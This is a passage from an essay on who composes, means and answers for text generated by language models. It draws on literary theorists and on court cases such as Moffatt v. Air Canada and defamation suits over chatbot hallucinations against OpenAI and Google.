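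Orr thinks that even a longer list of contents would fall short, because it wouldn't explain why developers chose some texts and rejected others. For instance, the programs that collect web pages can favour older, well-linked pages in English from institutions. Orr's point is relevant to Parrish's wish to understand how the output got its shape. A full list would still make it much easier than it is now to answer the simpler question of whose words a company took.

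### Where "collage" fits

"Collage" literally describes Parrish's cut-ups and the students' word-count models, which recombine words from an identifiable text. A large model's output is a collage in this sense only when it joins passages that the model has memorised, as it might if you asked for a page of famous lines about the sea. Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter*, the best-documented case of a large model reproducing its source, is a copy rather than a collage.

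The word is loosely true of the stories, speeches and poems that people get from a chatbot. Lu and colleagues found evidence that older models used more ready-made phrases than good human writers did, and stayed closer to existing sentences even when they changed the words. In the same way, we might call a politician's speech a patchwork of stock phrases without expecting to find the source of each one.

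The ransom note comparison is misleading when the output depends mainly on the problem or on what the user has typed. If a chatbot adds up your expenses or shortens your letter, the figures and most of the words come from you, so searching its training data for their source would be a waste of time.

A reader who isn't sure which description fits can at least search an OLMo model's training corpus for long matches, but for most commercial models only the company can do that.

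## Who answers for generated text

If a chatbot falsely calls someone an embezzler, that person needs to know who has to correct the mistake and whether a court would make them do it. Even a complete list of the model's training texts wouldn't help that person much.

If a large model's text is like a ransom note, it should be hard to find anyone who answers for it.

### Composing, meaning and answering

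Someone who writes a letter of complaint usually composes the words, means them, and answers for them if they turn out to be false or libellous. Other kinds of writing split these roles between people, and did so long before computers. A speechwriter composes a speech, but the politician who gives it claims to mean it and answers for it. If a letter to the editor libels someone, that person can often sue the newspaper, even if nobody there wrote the letter or agrees with it.

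The literary scholar Hannes Bajohr makes a similar separation in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (2024), which lists what readers ordinarily assume about an unfamiliar text: that a human produced it, that this person wanted to communicate something and, for some texts, that it belongs under an author's name. Having an author isn't quite the same as having someone who answers for the text. Michel Foucault, whose work on authorship Bajohr draws on, pointed out that a contract has a guarantor but no author.

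A language model composes the words in the sense that it picks the tokens. The people whose writing is in the corpus influenced those choices, but they wrote other sentences, and it would be odd to blame them for a new one. The developer trained the model, but nobody there reads an answer before the user sees it. A company that puts a chatbot on its website has decided to show customers whatever the chatbot produces. The person who typed the prompt may come to mean the words by reading them and deciding to use them.

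It is quite possible, then, that nobody means a given sentence. That leaves open whether anyone answers for it.

### Readers who stop asking

In December 1960, a German youth magazine printed a Christmas poem by "electronus". The magazine didn't reveal until the next issue that Theo Lutz had generated it on a mainframe computer. Bajohr quotes readers' letters about the poem. One complained about modern poets. Another reader didn't understand the poem but liked it, and had the impression "that there is something behind it". Only one recognised it as computer poetry.

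Bajohr expects this trust to give way to doubt as readers begin to wonder whether a machine wrote the text. He doesn't think the doubt can last, because no certificate can remove it and people won't tolerate it forever. Readers may eventually "simply lose interest in the question" and focus only on a text's content. He admits this is highly speculative, and expects literature to hold out longer than blog posts and brochures. He first gave the essay as a lecture in December 2022, more than a year before Parrish's talk, so it isn't a reply to her.

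If Bajohr is right, Parrish's wish to know whose voices she is speaking with may come to seem old-fashioned. But his examples of texts whose origin nobody asks about include street signs and weather forecasts. Drivers don't need to care who wrote a speed-limit sign because they know where to complain. If the council puts up the wrong number, they expect it to cancel their fines.

The philosopher David Gunkel goes further and welcomes text without an author. His June 2025 essay, *AI Signals The Death Of The Author*, argues that the author is a fairly recent invention. People wrote texts before the sixteenth century, but they didn't usually hold one person responsible for a text. That practice grew out of the Reformation, Descartes's philosophy and private property, and copyright law later built on it, once printing had made copies worth money. Gunkel then turns to Roland Barthes's "The Death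 of the Author" (1967), which located a text's meaning in its reader rather than in what its writer intended. (In the English translation quoted in Derrida for Linguists' *Barthes Reloaded* (2025), the author's death has to "ransom" the reader's birth, but the French refers only to paying for it.) Gunkel calls text from a model "literally unauthorized", but he thinks this merely exposes something that was true of all writing.

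This is hard to fault as an account of interpretation. Readers can find meaning in *Hamlet* without asking Shakespeare what he intended. But Gunkel calls the author a figure of "authority and accountability", and his argument is nearly all about authority. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a case that shows why accountability matters too. Google's AI-written search summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company in the state, and customers cancelled contracts. The argument that those customers supplied the meaning themselves would not help the company. It is suing Google for more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts.

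Gunkel, who doesn't mention Parrish, ends his essay by pointing out that readers can't be sure whether he or a model wrote it. But they know he signed it, and he would have been responsible either way if it had libelled someone.

Cybernetic Forests' *Data Prior to Language* draws a different lesson from Barthes, using "Weird Al" Yankovic's 1986 comic song "Christmas at Ground Zero", about celebrating Christmas during a nuclear war. After the attacks of September 2001, the title meant something Yankovic had never intended, so he avoided performing the song. He couldn't control what his words meant to listeners, but he could take responsibility for that meaning. A language model can't decide to withdraw anything, although its developer can. The essay also objects that people who invoke Barthes to defend generated text often then treat the model as an authority, so that this new author is "not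 dead enough".

### Intent and tradition

Leif Weatherby, who directs the lab where Parrish gave her talk, uses the term "remainder humanism" for the habit of defending whatever machines supposedly lack. In an interview with Manley about his book *Language Machines*, he summed it up as "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". He objects that people who argue this way have to keep retreating. Once chatbots could write fluently, he says, the linguist Emily Bender fell back on the claim that the essence of language is the speaker's intent. Weatherby prefers the structuralist view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, which would allow a system without intentions to produce real language.

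Weatherby comes close to agreeing with Parrish's 2021 argument that a model's text lacks illocutionary force, though that argument may look like another retreat of this kind. In a passage from his book quoted in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Farrell, 2025), he grants that a model "can indeed (and can only) write poetry", but adds that only a person can write a poem. The first half of his remark is almost the title of Parrish's earlier essay, but the remark doesn't address the comparison with a ransom note.

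Two readers raised good objections in the comments under Farrell's review. One, who had studied at Bologna when Umberto Eco worked there, recalled that structuralists themselves had to consider the speaker again, because they couldn't interpret even very simple sentences without guessing what somebody was trying to say. The other objected that people are losing the ability to tell whether a person or a model chose the words. This loss matters even if Weatherby is right about language, since a teacher marking an essay wants to know what the student can do.

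Weatherby's criticism also doesn't apply very well to accountability, because accountability is a status that other people assign, not a skill that a machine might soon acquire. An airline can be held accountable without having a mind. A chatbot could write better than any novelist and still have no money to pay damages. A legislature could change that by letting AI systems own property and be sued, even if their writing didn't improve.

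The statistician Cosma Shalizi offers an alternative to the view of a model's output as stolen, cut-up text. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, his slides for a March 2026 workshop talk at NYU, Shalizi (2026) describes generative AI as retrieval and synthesis, and as "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". Weatherby and Tyler Shoemaker invited him to speak. The slides don't mention Parrish.

Shalizi (2025) makes the fuller argument in an earlier blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He argues that having a chatbot write a job application puts you in a relationship with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier applications. Much of what you get from them is formula, and he thinks formulas are useful. Scientific papers, for instance, are all laid out in much the same way so that readers can quickly find out which chemicals the researchers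 used. People normally learn these formulas by reading a lot and trying to write the same sort of thing, whereas a model gives them the finished form at once.

Shalizi's picture works better than Parrish's for the job application, because nobody owns "I am writing to apply for the position of" and so nobody can have stolen it. It works less well for the copy of *Harry Potter* that researchers extracted from Llama, because that text came from one novelist rather than a tradition. Shalizi is aware of the problem. When he writes that "we" have filled the internet with text, he adds in a footnote that "we" includes "the sort of people who pirate huge numbers of novels".

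A tradition can't take responsibility for a job application either, so someone else has to. Farrell's essay *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, published in Programmable Mutter, compares models with the epic songs that Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers rebuilt each long song from stock phrases and scenes instead of memorising a fixed text, and would cut it short if the audience grew restless. There was no original, but Lord wrote that listeners knew a song as the singer's own "because he is before them". Farrell concludes that a language model resembles the tales and not the singer. On this account, the singer's claim to the song rests much more on performing it in front of people who can object than on having invented the words.

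### Signing generated text

Someone who puts their name to a model's text is in a similar position. The novelist Cory Doctorow did something like this by accident after an airline stranded him overnight in New York and an employee promised to reimburse his hotel. In *Plausible Sentence Generators*, Doctorow (2023) recalls his surprise at finding that he was using a chatbot to write prose, and that the prose was good. If he signed a chatbot's letter asking the airline for the money, the airline would know exactly who was demanding what, even though he hadn't composed the words.

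How far the signer also means the words depends on what they do before signing. If you check every sentence, cut the ones you disagree with and send the rest, you mean the letter about as much as a politician means a speech. If you don't read it, you still have to answer for it. Bajohr mentions a Manhattan lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief from ChatGPT citing cases that didn't exist. A judge fined him even though he hadn't invented the cases himself.

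Matějková and Ircing, in *The Author was Killed by an AI*, discuss the responsibility and credit that belong to people who use writing assistants. The law doesn't always give both to the same person. According to Slaw's *Large Language Models and the Death of the Author*, the US Copyright Office refuses to register works by language models. You could therefore be liable for every sentence of a generated pamphlet but unable to stop anyone from copying it.

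### Companies in court

Often nobody puts their name to generated text. If a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, a court has to decide who published it before it can make anyone pay. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists the system's owner, developer and deployer as possible publishers.

The best-known case in which the deployer had to pay is a small claim against Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

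In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He ruled that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website" and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

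Presumably nobody at Air Canada had meant to offer late refunds, but that didn't matter because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. A company can therefore be responsible for a sentence that nobody meant. This sentence may not have come from a large language model, since Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, because he thought a company was as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for its ordinary web pages.

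The radio host Mark Walters sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, for defamation, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, and it produced a summary in which he was accused of fraud and embezzlement. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the judge considered what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have concluded. ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) notes that Walters hadn't shown that the journalist believed the summary.

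Walters also lost because he was a public figure. American law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is hard to prove when a program composes the statement, because nobody at the company may know that it exists. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that a developer who takes steps against false output can't have acted with actual malice. If other courts agree, sometimes nobody will be liable for the words because nobody meant them, even though the company that made the program is known.

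Later rulings have been less favorable to developers. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google hadn't corrected the summaries after the publishers formally demanded that it stop. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* quotes the court's description of the summaries as Google's own "independent, new, and substantive statements". The pages the summaries cited didn't support them. Google had argued that users know to check AI answers, but the court thought a disclaimer insufficient, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The court's injunction is temporary, and Google said it would appeal.

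The German and American judges applied different laws to different facts. One journalist saw the false summary about Walters, whereas Google put its summaries at the top of a search page. In comments that longform.social reposted, a lawyer named Buchner says Google is liable more for publishing the output than for operating the AI, though he thinks courts could extend that liability to inaccurate AI generally.

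In July 2026 the activist Robby Starbuck got further than Walters had, when Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot produced false claims about him, including accusations of sexual assault. Adams called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026). The court has not found Google liable, and Starbuck still has to prove actual malice. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his theory for doing so, which relies on a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". A plaintiff who uses a chatbot this way has the awkward task of arguing that its output is reliable about the company but unreliable about him.

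### A kidnapper with a known address

A kidnapper means every word of a ransom note, but the police don't know where to find him. With a company's chatbot, the situation is nearly reversed, because anyone can find the company but perhaps nobody meant the words. Moffatt knew from the start to ask Air Canada for the money. Walters also knew whom to sue, and lost to OpenAI for other reasons.

The comparison with an anonymous kidnapper therefore fails for a chatbot on a company's own site. The complaint about the corpus still applies, and a ruling like the one against Air Canada doesn't address it, because Rivers had no reason to ask whose writing had gone into the chatbot.

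The comparison is also stronger once the text has left the company's site. If someone pastes a chatbot's answer into an unsigned review or posts it from a fake account, readers know neither who prompted it nor which model produced it. People have always been able to write anonymously, but their style sometimes gives them away. The FBI caught Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, after his brother recognised ideas and turns of phrase in the manifesto that the *Washington Post* printed in 1995. If Kaczynski could have had a chatbot reword the manifesto, his brother would have had only the ideas to recognise.
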